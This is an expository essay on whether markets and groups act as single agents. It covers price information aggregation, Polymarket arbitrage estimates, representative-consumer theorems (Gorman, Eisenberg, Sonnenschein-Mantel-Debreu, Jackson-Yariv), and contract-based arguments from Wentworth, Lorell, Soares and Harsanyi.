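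Plott and Sunder found that prices pooled the information either when the asset paid every trader the same amount or when there was a separate asset for each state. Prices did not pool it when a single asset paid different traders different amounts. One likely reason is that other traders couldn't tell whether a high bidder had good news or a generous payment schedule. Even the successes may be fragile, because Brice Corgnet, Mark DeSantis and David Porter later repeated the key markets and did not find the same strong evidence of pooling.

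### Why some errors remain

Information usually costs money to collect. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed that this prevents prices from revealing all of it. If prices did, anyone could learn the information for free by looking at them, so nobody would pay to collect it. But then prices would contain no information, and a trader who did some research could make a large profit.

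In their model, traders can pay a cost c for information about an asset's return, or try to infer it from the price. Random changes in supply also move the price, so the inference is imperfect. The market settles where both groups do equally well. If some traders buy the information and others do not, this happens when:

Var(return | price) / Var(return | information) = e^(2ac)

The left side is the ratio of the uncertainty left after seeing only the price to the uncertainty left after paying for the information. Here a measures how much traders dislike risk. If ac is 0.05, people who see only the price face about 11% more variance than those who pay for the information. The ratio is 1 only if the information is free. A price can therefore be efficient relative to people who have done no research but not relative to those who have.

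Some pricing errors are easy to spot in prediction markets. Polymarket, a large online prediction market, sells YES and NO shares on each possible outcome of an event. A YES share pays $1 if the outcome happens, and a NO share pays $1 if it doesn't. When exactly one of the outcomes will happen, one YES share on each should cost $1 in total. If the set costs 95 cents, a trader can buy it for a guaranteed 5-cent profit, a trade known as arbitrage.

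*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri et al., 2025) looked for arbitrage in Polymarket markets that ended between April 2024 and April 2025. It found at least one opportunity in 7,051 of the 17,218 yes-or-no questions, and in 662 of the 1,578 markets that linked several such questions. It estimated that traders had made $39.6 million from arbitrage, including about $2 million by a single account. For comparison, Polymarket's trading volume during the 2024 elections was over $3.7 billion.

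This estimate is probably much too high. Saguillo and colleagues counted purchases as one arbitrage if the same account made them within roughly half an hour to an hour of each other. Suppose someone buys a YES share for 40 cents and then, after good news, buys a NO share for 50 cents. She has locked in a profit of 10 cents, but she could have lost money if the news had been bad.

Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, used a stricter test. They counted a profit only if the trader put together a complete set of shares within ten minutes, or used a Polymarket tool to convert shares acquired in the previous ten seconds or so. They found $291,424 for the same year, about 1% of the $29 million that the earlier study attributed to markets with several outcomes. The stricter test misses traders who worked more slowly or left out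 very unlikely outcomes, so the true figure is probably between the two.

The earlier study attributed most of the remaining $10.6 million to traders who bought or sold YES and NO shares on the same question. Gebele and colleagues left these trades out because Polymarket matches both kinds of share in a single set of orders. They checked about 308 million messages from the exchange in one week of May 2026 and found only 20 isolated mismatches between YES and NO orders. Such opportunities therefore now seem almost non-existent, although the check came more than a year after the trades in the earlier study.

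Gebele and colleagues also found that errors are much more common when correcting them ties up money. Polymarket's tool immediately converts a set of NO shares into cash and YES shares, but no tool does the reverse. A trader who buys a complete set of YES shares for 95 cents usually has to wait until the event is over to collect her $1. In sample hours from April and May 2026, they counted 2,098 episodes in which YES shares were too cheap compared with NO shares, and only 36 in which NO shares were too cheap. Of the 624 episodes whose length they examined, 366 lasted at least 50 minutes, while most of the others ended within seconds.

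Paying 95 cents now to receive $1 in a year returns about 5%, which may not be enough for a trader who has other uses for the money. Part of the 5-cent gap therefore reflects the wait, not a mistake about the chances. Prices can also be inaccurate when there is no arbitrage. Prices of 60, 30 and 10 cents add up to $1 even if the true chances are 10%, 30% and 60%. Finding prices that don't add up takes only arithmetic, but correcting wrong prices that do add up requires someone who knows more about the event and has money to bet on it.

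## When economists can treat a market as one consumer

The representative agent is an imaginary consumer who receives a whole population's income. Such an agent exists, in the sense most relevant here, if there is some utility function that the consumer could maximize and so buy exactly what the population buys in total, at every set of prices.

In economics, a person's demand is what she would buy at given prices with a given income, and aggregate demand is the sum of everyone's demands. This setting differs slightly from Wentworth's argument, where an outsider makes offers that the market can refuse. Here each person takes prices as given and spends her income as she likes, so the group always ends up with some basket of goods. Economists can treat the group as one consumer if a single shopper with the same total income would choose the same baskets.

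### When it doesn't matter who has the money

Suppose we take a dollar from Alice and give it to Bob. If this changes what they buy in total, no single utility function can explain their purchases both before and after, because prices and total income are the same in both cases. A representative agent can therefore describe the market under every distribution of income only if everybody would spend an extra dollar in the same way.

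The economist W. M. Gorman worked out which tastes have this property. According to LaFrance, in *Aggregation Theory for Incomplete Systems*, Gorman derived the necessary and sufficient conditions in 1953 and the matching form of the utility functions in 1961. It is easiest to state in terms of indirect utility, which is the highest utility a person can reach at prices p with income yᵢ:

vᵢ(p, yᵢ) = aᵢ(p) + b(p)yᵢ

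The function aᵢ can differ from person to person, but b must be the same for everyone. A standard result called Roy's identity then gives person i's demand for good k:

xᵢₖ = −[∂aᵢ/∂pₖ + yᵢ ∂b/∂pₖ] / b(p)

Income appears only in the second term, where everyone's income is multiplied by the same factor, so only total income matters when we add up the demands.

For example, suppose Alice's utility is peppers + 20 ln(mushrooms), and Bob's is peppers + 50 ln(mushrooms). If both goods cost $1, Alice buys 20 mushrooms, Bob buys 50, and they spend whatever is left on peppers. If we move $10 from Alice to Bob, she buys ten fewer peppers and he buys ten more, so the totals stay the same. A single consumer with utility peppers + 70 ln(mushrooms) would make the same total purchases.

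This stops working if Alice has less than $20, because she then has no spending on peppers left to cut. If incomes can fall to zero, the conditions become much stricter. Someone with no income buys nothing, so if everyone spends each extra dollar the same way, they must all buy goods in the same proportions at every income, which means they have identical homothetic tastes. Huang and colleagues found the same condition for their two traders.

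### When everyone's share of income is fixed

We can relax Gorman's requirement by letting the representative agent depend on how income is distributed. In 1961 Edmund Eisenberg showed that if everyone has homothetic tastes, even different ones, and receives a fixed share of total income, then aggregate demand is the same as a single consumer's.

In the earlier market example, Alice spends two-thirds of her income on peppers and Bob spends one-third of his. If Alice has a share s of their income, together they therefore spend (1 + s)/3 of it on peppers and (2 − s)/3 on mushrooms. A single consumer would divide her spending in the same way if her utility were:

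(1 + s)/3 × ln(peppers) + (2 − s)/3 × ln(mushrooms)

With 100 of each good, the earlier formula gives a mushroom a price of (2 − s)/(1 + s) peppers. This is 2/3 of a pepper if Alice has 80% of the income and 3/2 if she has 20%. If an outsider offers one pepper for one mushroom, the first market will accept and the second will refuse. The market has a utility function for each distribution of income, but no single function works for all of them.

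Eisenberg's result therefore does not conflict with Wentworth's claim. In the earlier example, the utility function for equal shares was correct at the start, but the first deal changed the shares, so that function was no longer correct.

For other homothetic tastes, Eisenberg's utility function is harder to find. If person k has utility uₖ and a share βₖ of total income, the group's utility from a basket x is the largest value of

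(u₁(x₁)/β₁)^β₁ × (u₂(x₂)/β₂)^β₂ × …

over all the ways of dividing x into parts x₁, x₂ and so on. This means solving a new maximization problem for every basket.

Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2023), in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, found a simpler route through the cost of living. Let Eₖ(p) be the lowest cost at which person k can reach one unit of utility. Then the group's cost of living satisfies:

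ln E(p) = β₁ ln E₁(p) + β₂ ln E₂(p) + …

If peppers become 1% more expensive, Alice's cost of living rises by about two-thirds of a percent, because she spends two-thirds of her income on them. Bob spends a third of his income on peppers, so his cost of living rises by about a third of a percent. The group's cost of living must rise by the average of these two amounts, weighted by income, because the group's spending share on peppers is the same weighted average of Alice's and Bob's shares. The formula adds up these effects over larger price changes.

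With this method, Sandomirskiy and Ushchev can work out what kinds of group behaviour different tastes produce. A group can appear to substitute one good for another even when none of its members does. Suppose one person buys only peppers and another buys only mushrooms. If each person's share of their combined income is fixed, together they buy exactly what one consumer would buy if she liked both and always spent a fixed fraction of her income on each.

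Recent work extends these results to models of brand choice, in which each shopper picks one product and buys as much of it as she wants. *Discrete/continuous choice models and representative consumer theory* shows that a broad class of these models has a representative consumer if tastes are homothetic and shoppers can buy any fraction of a unit. An earlier account of the work, *Discrete choice models and representative consumer theory*, adds that the usual conditions for recovering a utility function from demand fail when products are indivisible.

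### When prices change who is rich

Most people earn their income by selling something, such as their labour, so a change in prices also changes how income is distributed. Economists study this in a model where each person starts with some goods, sells them at market prices and spends the proceeds. A person's excess demand for a good is the amount they want minus the amount they started with.

Three properties of individual excess demand carry over to the total for the whole market:

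- Continuity: a small change in prices causes only a small change in excess demand.
- Walras' law: the total value of excess demand, at the current prices, is zero. This is because everyone spends exactly what their goods are worth.
- Homogeneity: multiplying every price by the same number changes nothing.

The Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorem shows that no other properties carry over from individual to total excess demand. For any function of prices with these three properties, and any minimum relative price above zero, there is a group of ordinary utility maximizers whose total excess demand equals that function at all prices above the minimum. Chiappori and Ekeland, in *Individual Excess Demands*, prove that if the function is also smooth, the group can be any size with at least as many people as goods. Sonnenschein (1972) started this line of work in *Market Excess Demand Functions*,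 which showed that the excess demand for a single good can follow any polynomial over some range of prices.

With two goods, two people are enough to produce any pattern of total excess demand. Suppose Bob buys mushrooms at every price and Alice sells them at every price. When the price rises, Bob can no longer afford his old purchase, so he can buy more mushrooms or fewer without contradicting his earlier choice. Alice has the same freedom when the price falls. If we want a total excess demand of five mushrooms at some price, we can let Bob buy 25 and Alice sell 20, and we can adjust the two amounts in the same way at every other price. Chiappori and Ekeland's proof uses a similar freedom to adjust the size of each person's trades when there are more goods.

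One property that can disappear is the weak axiom of revealed preference. It requires that if someone chooses basket X when she could afford a different basket Y, she never chooses Y when she could afford X. Every consumer with a utility function and a single best choice at each set of prices obeys it.

A group can easily violate it. Suppose Alice now eats two mushrooms with every pepper, and Bob eats two peppers with every mushroom. Alice owns 100 mushrooms and Bob owns 100 peppers. If a mushroom costs half a pepper, Alice wants to sell 50 mushrooms for 25 peppers, and Bob wants to buy 40 mushrooms for 20 peppers. If a mushroom costs two peppers, Alice wants to sell only 20 mushrooms, and Bob wants to buy only 25. The first row of the table shows the totals they want to consume, and the second row shows what those totals would be if each of them owned half of everything instead.

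| | A mushroom costs half a pepper | A mushroom costs two peppers |
|---|---|---|
| Alice owns the mushrooms and Bob owns the peppers | 90 mushrooms, 105 peppers | 105 mushrooms, 90 peppers |
| Each owns half of everything | 105 mushrooms, 97.5 peppers | 97.5 mushrooms, 105 peppers |

In the first row, the pair wants more mushrooms when mushrooms are more expensive, because the higher price makes Alice richer and she eats mostly mushrooms. At the low price, their goods are worth 150 peppers, and the basket they want at the high price would cost 142.5. At the high price, their goods are worth 300 peppers, and the basket they want at the low price would cost 285. At each price, they could have afforded the basket they want at the other price with something left over, which violates the weak axiom.

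If one person made these choices, we would infer that she preferred each basket to the other, and an outsider could charge her for switching back and forth. This doesn't work on Alice and Bob. Suppose they have 90 mushrooms and 105 peppers, divided as they would be at the low price, and an outsider offers to swap these for 105 mushrooms and 90 peppers. Bob needs 40 mushrooms and 80 peppers to be as well off as before, which would leave Alice with ten peppers instead of 25, so she refuses. If they start with the other basket, divided as it would be at the high price, keeping Alice as well off after the reverse swap would leave Bob with ten mushrooms instead of 25, so he refuses.

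The pair therefore rejects both swaps and leaves the two baskets unranked, so its preferences are incomplete rather than circular. When a person chooses X over Y, we can usually infer that she would not willingly trade X for Y plus a small loss, or later do the reverse. We cannot infer this about a group, because its choice also depends on which members were richer at the time.

The violation disappears in the second row of the table, where each person owns the same fraction of every good, so a change in prices can't shift wealth between them. Quah explains in *The Aggregate Weak Axiom in a Financial Economy through Dominant Substitution Effects* that the aggregate obeys the weak axiom in this case if each person's purchases also respond to prices in a regular way when her wealth is fixed. He adds that obeying the weak axiom makes the market much better behaved but does not guarantee a representative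 consumer.

Most economists cared about this good behaviour. They wanted to know that a market has one equilibrium, meaning one set of prices at which people want exactly what is available, and that prices return to it after a disturbance. In the first row, a price of one pepper per mushroom is an equilibrium, but any higher price makes people want more mushrooms than are available, which pushes the price up further.

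Making people more alike does not necessarily make a market behave like one consumer. *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (Kirman, 1992) describes a 1986 proof by Kirman and K.-J. Koch that aggregate excess demand can be any function with the three properties, even if everyone has identical tastes and almost identical incomes. The proof does not cover people with exactly equal incomes, who would all behave the same way.

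### The weighted sum that a market maximizes

Although aggregate demand can take almost any form, each competitive equilibrium does maximize something. In 1960 Takashi Negishi showed that, under standard assumptions, an equilibrium maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's utilities:

w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Person i's weight wᵢ is 1 divided by the extra utility she would get from another dollar. Each person buys peppers until the extra utility from another pepper equals its price multiplied by the extra utility from another dollar. Multiplying her utility by wᵢ cancels the second factor, so another pepper adds exactly its price to each pepper buyer's weighted utility. The same is true of mushrooms. Moving goods from one person to another therefore can't raise the weighted sum of utilities.

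With the logarithmic tastes from the market example, an extra dollar is worth 1 divided by a person's wealth, so the weights there were proportional to wealth. If Alice has 80% of the wealth, the market maximizes 0.8 times her utility plus 0.2 times Bob's. Dividing each total to maximize this sum gives the same utility function as Eisenberg's theorem for s = 0.8, apart from a constant.

However, this doesn't give the market a single utility function, because trade changes wealth and so changes the weights. Negishi's result is closely related to a more general fact. When everyone's utility is concave, meaning that additional goods bring diminishing benefits, every Pareto-efficient arrangement maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities, as Jackson and Yariv (2018) mention in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*. If a group's current position is Pareto-efficient, we can therefore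 infer that some weights fit that position, but not how the group would choose in another.

The group would behave like one agent if something held the weights fixed. Paul Samuelson described such a case in 1956. A family pools its income and redistributes it whenever prices change, so that it always maximizes the same social welfare function, a rule for ranking outcomes by all the members' utilities. The family then buys what a single consumer would. With logarithmic tastes and equal weights, for example, the family would always give Alice and Bob half of the income each. In some models, complete insurance markets can also fix the weights by letting people insure in advance against changes in their wealth.

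Deliberate redistribution is sufficient for a representative consumer, but not necessary. Jerison's *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer* (2023, first circulated in 1984) shows that aggregate demand can match a single consumer's even when the income distribution that produced it isn't optimal under any social welfare function. If a group's purchases fit a utility function, that is therefore not evidence that its members have agreed on a common goal.

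### Kirman's case against the representative agent

Kirman thought the representative agent deserved "a decent burial". In his view, economists adopted it largely because they wanted models built on individual choices, with a unique and stable equilibrium. The Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorem had shown that ordinary assumptions about individuals do not guarantee such an equilibrium, so economists treated the whole economy as one individual. Such a model also leaves little room for trade, because it has only one consumer.

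Kirman also argued that a representative agent who matches the population today may not match it after a policy change. For example, if a tax reduces Alice's share of income from 80% to 20%, the utility function that described the pair before the tax will give the wrong price afterwards. He cited a model by Paul Kupiec and Steven Sharpe of rules that limit borrowing to buy shares. The rules affect only some investors, so studying how the original representative investor responds to them would be misleading.

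Tests of these models are also hard to interpret. Economists had found that American consumption varied less than a standard theory predicted from changes in income. The theory might be wrong about individuals, or the population might simply not act like one individual. Richard Clarida showed that a population of people of different ages could produce consumption as smooth as what economists observed, even if every person followed the theory.

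One of Kirman's objections, drawn from Jerison's work, is that a representative agent may prefer the first of two situations when every actual person prefers the second, even if the agent's choices match aggregate demand perfectly. Jerison gave a numerical example with two people whose shares of total income are fixed.

For example, suppose the price of mushrooms rises in two small steps, and after each step Alice and Bob together receive just enough extra income to keep the representative agent as well off as before. Because they divide this income in fixed shares, one gets slightly too much and the other slightly too little. In the first step, Alice is $1.00 short and Bob has $1.00 too much. By the second step, their spending patterns have changed, so Alice has $1.02 too much and Bob is $1.02 short. The errors cancel in the total at each step, so the representative agent is indifferent.

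But a dollar buys more before the second price rise than after it, especially for someone who would spend most of it on mushrooms. Suppose a dollar in the first step is worth $1.05 in the second step to Alice, but only $1.01 to Bob. Alice has lost $1.05 and gained $1.02, while Bob has gained $1.01 and lost $1.02, so both are worse off. If we give the pair an extra cent, the representative agent prefers the new situation, but Alice and Bob both still prefer the old one.

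### The modelers' defence

Kirman reports that economists traditionally defend the representative agent as a convenient fiction. They argue that if the economy is nearly always in equilibrium, individuals' trades are small movements around it, and one consumer can describe the overall path. Kirman replies that this assumes the economy returns to equilibrium when disturbed, which the theory does not guarantee.

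Jerison offers a better defence of these models, even though his own example helped to discredit them. In *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers* (1997), he calculates that a payment of less than 0.5% of total income would remove the disagreement in that example. He also constructs an example with a much larger disagreement, in which the actual consumers need 56% more income than the representative agent does to compensate for a doubled price. But that example involves a Giffen good, a very rare kind of good that people buy more of when its price rises. He also proves that the disagreement must be small if the representative agent has homothetic tastes, as it does in most macroeconomic models.

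In one of these models, by Robert Lucas, the representative agent would give up 42% of her initial consumption to raise its growth rate from 3% to 6%. This preference is surprisingly strong, but Jerison concludes that a conflict between her preferences and those of the actual consumers cannot explain it.

Jerison also points out that data on total purchases rarely violate the strong axiom, a stricter version of the weak axiom that also rules out longer cycles of choices. This is some evidence for representative agents, but it is weak when incomes grow steadily. If a country becomes richer every year, people usually could not have afforded this year's basket last year, so their choices could rarely violate the axiom.

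A representative agent can also mislead without disagreeing with everyone. In an example scaled up from Sandomirskiy and Ushchev, a population has $300 and always spends a third of it on peppers and the rest on mushrooms. A tariff changes the price of peppers from $1 to $5 and the price of mushrooms from $8 to $5. For a representative agent who likes both, this is as bad as losing $60 at the old prices.

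But the population may consist of one person with $100 who buys only peppers and another with $200 who buys only mushrooms. The first can now buy 20 peppers instead of 100, which is like losing $80. The second can buy 40 mushrooms instead of 25, which is like gaining $120. Together they gain $40. Both populations have the same aggregate demand at every price, so we can't determine from data on total purchases whether the tariff causes an overall gain or loss. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev show that, by this measure, the representative agent always gives the most pessimistic estimate consistent with the data.

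This seems a more serious practical problem than Jerison's, because ordinary differences in taste are enough to cause it. It affects economists who use the representative agent to judge whether people are better off, but not those who only want to predict total purchases when income shares stay the same.

Differences between people can also make aggregate demand more regular. Kirman describes Werner Hildenbrand's result that if each higher income class contains a smaller share of the population, total demand for a good falls when its price rises, even if this isn't true of every individual. Jean-Michel Grandmont found that when tastes are sufficiently spread out, the market has a unique and stable equilibrium, and people don't need to maximize utility as long as they stay within their budgets. Orderly market behaviour doesn't require rational individuals, as Gode and Sunder's experiment with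 random traders also showed, and it is poor evidence that the market itself is rational.

### Jackson and Yariv's impossibility theorem

Jackson and Yariv asked a different question from Gorman and Eisenberg. Economists usually choose a class of utility functions, such as those of people who differ only in how much they dislike risk, and assume that the representative agent belongs to the same class. Let V(x; a) be the utility that a person with characteristic a gets from goods x. A representative agent with characteristic ā must satisfy:

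λ₁V(x₁; a₁) + … + λₙV(xₙ; aₙ) = V(λ₁x₁ + … + λₙxₙ; ā)

for every way of allocating goods. The λs are weights that add up to 1, such as the fractions of the population with each characteristic. The left side is the population's average utility, and the right side is the representative agent's utility from the average allocation.

They proved that this is possible only if V(x; a) = c·x + h(a), where c·x is the sum of each good's quantity times a fixed number. Every additional mushroom would have to be worth the same as the last, and everyone would have to value mushrooms equally. This is because the right side depends only on the average allocation, so moving a mushroom between two people with equal weights cannot change it. One person's loss must therefore always equal the other's gain. Almost no utility function that economists use has this form.

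When everybody shares the same goods, as with a public park, the condition is weaker. The utility function must have the form h(a)f(x) + g(x), which still excludes most common models. For example, suppose Alice and Bob share a reward x, and each has constant relative risk aversion, meaning that their dislike of risking a given fraction of the reward doesn't depend on its size. Alice's coefficient is 0.2, and Bob, who is more cautious, has a coefficient of 0.8. If we average their utilities with equal weights, the pair's coefficient is 0.5 when the reward is 1, but about 0.24 when it is 100. The pair becomes less cautious as the reward grows, so unlike Alice and Bob, it doesn't have constant relative risk aversion. Jackson and Yariv had earlier found a similar problem for groups whose members discount the future at different rates.

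A group can have a utility function even when this theorem applies. For example, Alice and Bob's average utility is a utility function for choosing between shared rewards, and someone who maximized it would have complete and transitive preferences. Jackson and Yariv note that a representative agent for shared goods exists if the class of allowed utility functions includes all concave functions. They prove only that her utility function usually can't have the same special form as those of the people she represents.

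The theorem for private goods requires the equation to hold for every allocation, including very wasteful ones, whereas Eisenberg's representative only has to match what people actually buy. For each fixed division of income, the pair who spend fixed fractions on peppers and mushrooms have a representative who also spends fixed fractions, yet they fail Jackson and Yariv's test.

Thomas Kwa and Ryan Kidd, two AI safety researchers, reviewed this literature to see whether it answered Wentworth's question. They found no result general enough to do so, and a bounty for relevant papers produced none either. They concluded that Gorman, and Jackson and Yariv, assume too much about the form of the representative's preferences. Kwa thought economists very likely do not use the term "representative agent" for the broader question of whether a market has any complete preference ordering.

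This is mostly right about the two results they examined closely, but less so about the rest of the field. *What a Difference a Sum (∑) Makes* (2012) traces the Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorem to earlier work on integrability, the problem of deciding whether some utility function could produce a person's demand. The theorem extends this problem to whole markets, where the utility function need not resemble any one person's. But the theorem is about how purchases respond to prices, so it doesn't settle which offers a group would accept from a given starting point.

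The difference matters for the puzzle that Wentworth and Lorell left open. They suggested that if real markets have no representative agent, somebody should be able to profit by arranging the missing contracts. But the market in the first row of the table has no representative agent, and its equilibrium at a price of one is still Pareto-efficient. Since no reallocation of the goods at that point would benefit both Alice and Bob, an intermediary would earn nothing by arranging one. Any unclaimed gain would have to come from agreements made in advance about how to respond to future prices or offers.

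## The case that competent participants turn the aggregate into one agent

Soares argues that competent participants in a market would agree in advance how to respond to future offers, and that the market would then act as one agent.

### Accepting both offers and sharing the gain

In the dialogue, Wentworth argues that a market can miss a sure gain even if we define its preferences over who gets what, as Soares suggests, rather than over total holdings. Suppose an outsider makes two offers:

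- Alice loses one pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms.
- Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms.

Alice refuses the first and Bob refuses the second, because each would lose something and get nothing back. But if they had accepted both, Alice would have two more peppers and Bob would be no worse off.

Soares says that competent people would accept both offers. Alice would then give Bob one of her two extra peppers as a side payment, separate from any trade at the market price. Wentworth points out that the argument depends on such payments being possible. Soares agrees, but he expects people to fight to make them possible, because otherwise they lose out on peppers.

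Sometimes Alice and Bob can share a gain without a side payment. Suppose they know they will receive one of two equally likely offers. Either Alice will gain $1,000,000 and Bob will lose $1, or Bob will gain $1,000,000 and Alice will lose $1. If they agree in advance to accept whichever offer comes, each expects to gain $499,999.50.

When the offer arrives, one of them has to give up a dollar and get nothing for it. An enforceable contract would make them do it. Soares thinks that sufficiently rational agents would pay even without a contract. He relies on logical decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if she were deciding what everyone who reasons the same way will do. Bob pays because, if people who reason like him refused, Alice would have refused in his place, and he would have had no chance at the million. This view of rationality is controversial, but Soares's argument doesn't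 depend on it where enforceable contracts are available.

Whenever a market seems to miss a gain, Soares suggests asking whether the participants could find some way to end up richer if they were all clever and eager to get more goods. This is a good reason to doubt that such people would keep missing an obvious gain. But it doesn't show that a group that misses no gains has a utility function, which is what Wentworth and Lorell set out to argue.

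### A contract to give up vetoes

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell imagine that they are choosing a pizza together and have these utilities:

| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Somebody occasionally offers to replace John and David's pizza with another kind, and either of them can veto the change. They both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so they accept that change. But John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. Their preferences as a pair are strongly incomplete, because they rank pepperoni above mushroom but don't rank anchovy against either one.

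Before any offers arrive, John and David could sign a contract in which John agrees to let them trade mushroom for anchovy and David agrees to let them trade anchovy for pepperoni. The pair would then rank all five pizzas, from best to worst, as sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

To see what this is worth, suppose they start with cheese and get three offers, each equally likely to be any of the five pizzas. Without a contract, a pair with a mushroom pizza gives it up only for pepperoni or sausage, so they still have it after the next offer with probability 0.6. The chance that they end up with mushroom is:

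0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.104

The three terms cover the cases where they get the mushroom pizza from the first, second or third offer. If John gives up his veto, they also accept anchovy, so the 0.6 becomes 0.4 and the total falls to 0.056. The same method gives the other chances:

| | No contract | Only John gives up his veto | Both give up their vetoes | John gives up his veto, and David gives up his with probability 7/9 |
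|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of mushroom | 0.104 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Chance of anchovy | 0.168 | 0.224 | 0.152 | 0.168 |
| Chance of pepperoni | 0.232 | 0.224 | 0.296 | 0.280 |
| David's expected utility | 3.024 | 3.128 | 3.056 | 3.072 |
| John's expected utility | 3.024 | 2.960 | 3.104 | 3.072 |

The chances of cheese (0.008) and sausage (0.488) are always the same.

The last column uses Wentworth and Lorell's method of choosing the probabilities so that the chance of anchovy does not change. The contract then only moves a probability of 0.048 from mushroom to pepperoni. Both men like pepperoni one point more than mushroom, so each gains 0.048.

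They randomize because a simple exchange of concessions might not benefit both sides. If they rarely had a chance to go from mushroom to anchovy but often had a chance to go from anchovy to pepperoni, David would give up a lot and get little in return. But some pair of probabilities always keeps the chance of anchovy the same as it was without a contract. John's concession makes anchovy more likely, and David's makes it less likely. If making both concessions certain lowers the chance of anchovy, as it does here, we can keep John's certain and lower the probability of David's. The chance of anchovy then rises smoothly and ends up above its original value, so it must equal that value at some point along the way. If making both concessions certain raises the chance of anchovy, we lower the probability of John's instead.

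In this example, both men would gain even if they simply gave up their vetoes, although John would gain more. Randomizing makes their gains equal, but with probability 2/9 David keeps his veto and John's expected utility falls to 2.960, less than he would have had with no contract. John would then want to back out, so the contract has to be binding.

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, because a group that has them can always gain by signing another contract. Its members stop signing contracts only when no strong incompleteness is left. We can then treat any options still unranked as ties and give the group a utility function.

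A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* objected that a randomized contract can still miss gains. If David gives up his veto only a third of the time, a pair that goes from mushroom to anchovy will usually refuse the next step to pepperoni. The reply was that a contract only has to improve on having no contract to show that the original preferences were wasteful, even if a better contract is available.

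The argument works only if there is some chance of each kind of offer. If nobody ever offers pepperoni to a pair with an anchovy pizza, David has nothing to give John in return for his concession. The argument also assumes that the men expect the same offers, since otherwise they may not find probabilities that suit them both.

A more awkward assumption is that they plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. If vegetarians often swapped sausage pizzas for mushroom ones, John and David should sometimes accept a mushroom pizza they don't want, to exchange later. Its value would fall as the time left for trading ran out. Wentworth and Lorell therefore suggest that the members should agree on a whole plan instead of a fixed ranking of pizzas. The original version still fits a system if a designer or evolution set its preferences in advance. Thornley objects that a system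 that plans ahead can avoid waste without completing its preferences.

### Why an efficient plan maximizes a weighted sum

A more general argument covers whole plans. A joint plan is a rule for how the group will respond to every possible series of offers. We can plot each plan as a point on a graph, with David's expected utility on the horizontal axis and John's on the vertical axis.

The group can also toss a coin at the start to choose between two plans. If the coin is fair, each man's expected utility is halfway between what the two plans would give him. With a biased coin, the group can reach any other point on the straight line between the points for the two plans. The set of points it can reach is therefore convex, meaning it has no holes or dents.

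If a plan is Pareto-efficient, its point lies on the upper right edge of this set. Because the edge has no dents, we can draw a straight line through the point that leaves the whole set on one side. The slope of the line gives two weights, and no other plan has a higher value of:

w₁ × (David's expected utility) + w₂ × (John's expected utility)

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) applies this argument to a machine that acts on behalf of two people. If both people have the same beliefs, the weighted sum of their expected utilities equals the expected value of w₁u₁ + w₂u₂, so the group maximizes the expected value of a single utility function. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) derives this formula as a special case of a result that also covers people whose beliefs differ.

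In the pizza example, compare the plan where both men give up their vetoes with the plan where only John does. The second plan gives David 0.072 more utility and John 0.144 less. John loses twice as much as David gains, so the two plans have the same weighted total if David's utility has a weight of 2/3 and John's has a weight of 1/3. With these weights, the pair's utility is 0 for cheese, 4/3 for mushroom, 7/3 for both anchovy and pepperoni, and 4 for sausage. The randomized contract has the same weighted total as the two plans, and no plan has a higher one. Under that contract, the pair acts as one agent that is indifferent between anchovy and pepperoni, and David's random veto decides between them.

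When applied to a plan made before any offers arrive, the result means that the same weights govern the group's response to every series of offers, which removes path dependence. If the response to one series didn't fit those weights, we could increase the weighted sum by changing that response and leaving the others alone. The result would mean little if it applied only to single choices, because we can find weights to fit almost any efficient choice after the fact.

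Members who make decisions separately also need to use the same weights. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) argues this for cases where each person's decisions contribute separately to everyone's utility. Suppose Alice can give up 1 point of her own utility to give Bob 1.5, and Bob can do the same for her. If each counts their own points double, both will refuse, since 1.5 is less than 2. If they weight both people's points equally, both will accept and each will gain half a point.

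Maximizing the weighted sum does not guarantee Pareto efficiency if a member's weight is zero. If Bob has no weight, the group does whatever is best for Alice, but several plans may be equally good for her and some may be needlessly bad for Bob. The weighted sum is the same for all of these plans. *Pareto Optimal Centralized Risk Sharing with Multiple Agents* (2026) deals with this by working in stages. If a Pareto-efficient decision is also the best one for one member, it remains Pareto-efficient for the others among the decisions that are equally good for that member. We can therefore maximize Alice's utility first and use Bob's to break ties.

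### Harsanyi's theorem and Diamond's objection

John Harsanyi had reached the same formula by a different argument in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. He assumed that every member of a society maximizes expected utility, that the society's own preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and that the society is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are. The society's utility function must then be a weighted sum of its members'. If the society also prefers any prospect that benefits someone and harms nobody, all the weights are positive.

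Harsanyi's theorem therefore gives the form that a group's utility function must take if the group has one. The theorem assumes that the group has a utility function, so it does not show that a group will come to have one. The argument from convexity shows this for groups that can agree on an efficient plan.

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* emphasizes that other ways of combining utilities can lead a group to make choices that every member dislikes. For example, suppose a group cares about equality and so defines its utility as that of its worst-off member. It can give Alice and Bob 4 points each, or toss a coin to decide who gets 10 points and who gets none. The group chooses 4 points each, because the toss is certain to leave someone with nothing. But Alice and Bob would both prefer the toss, which gives each of them an expected utility of 5.

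*Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* discusses whether the numbers in Harsanyi's theorem measure well-being, which philosophers dispute. The answer is important for ethics, but less so for deciding whether a group behaves like one agent, because for that purpose the numbers only have to describe how the group's members choose.

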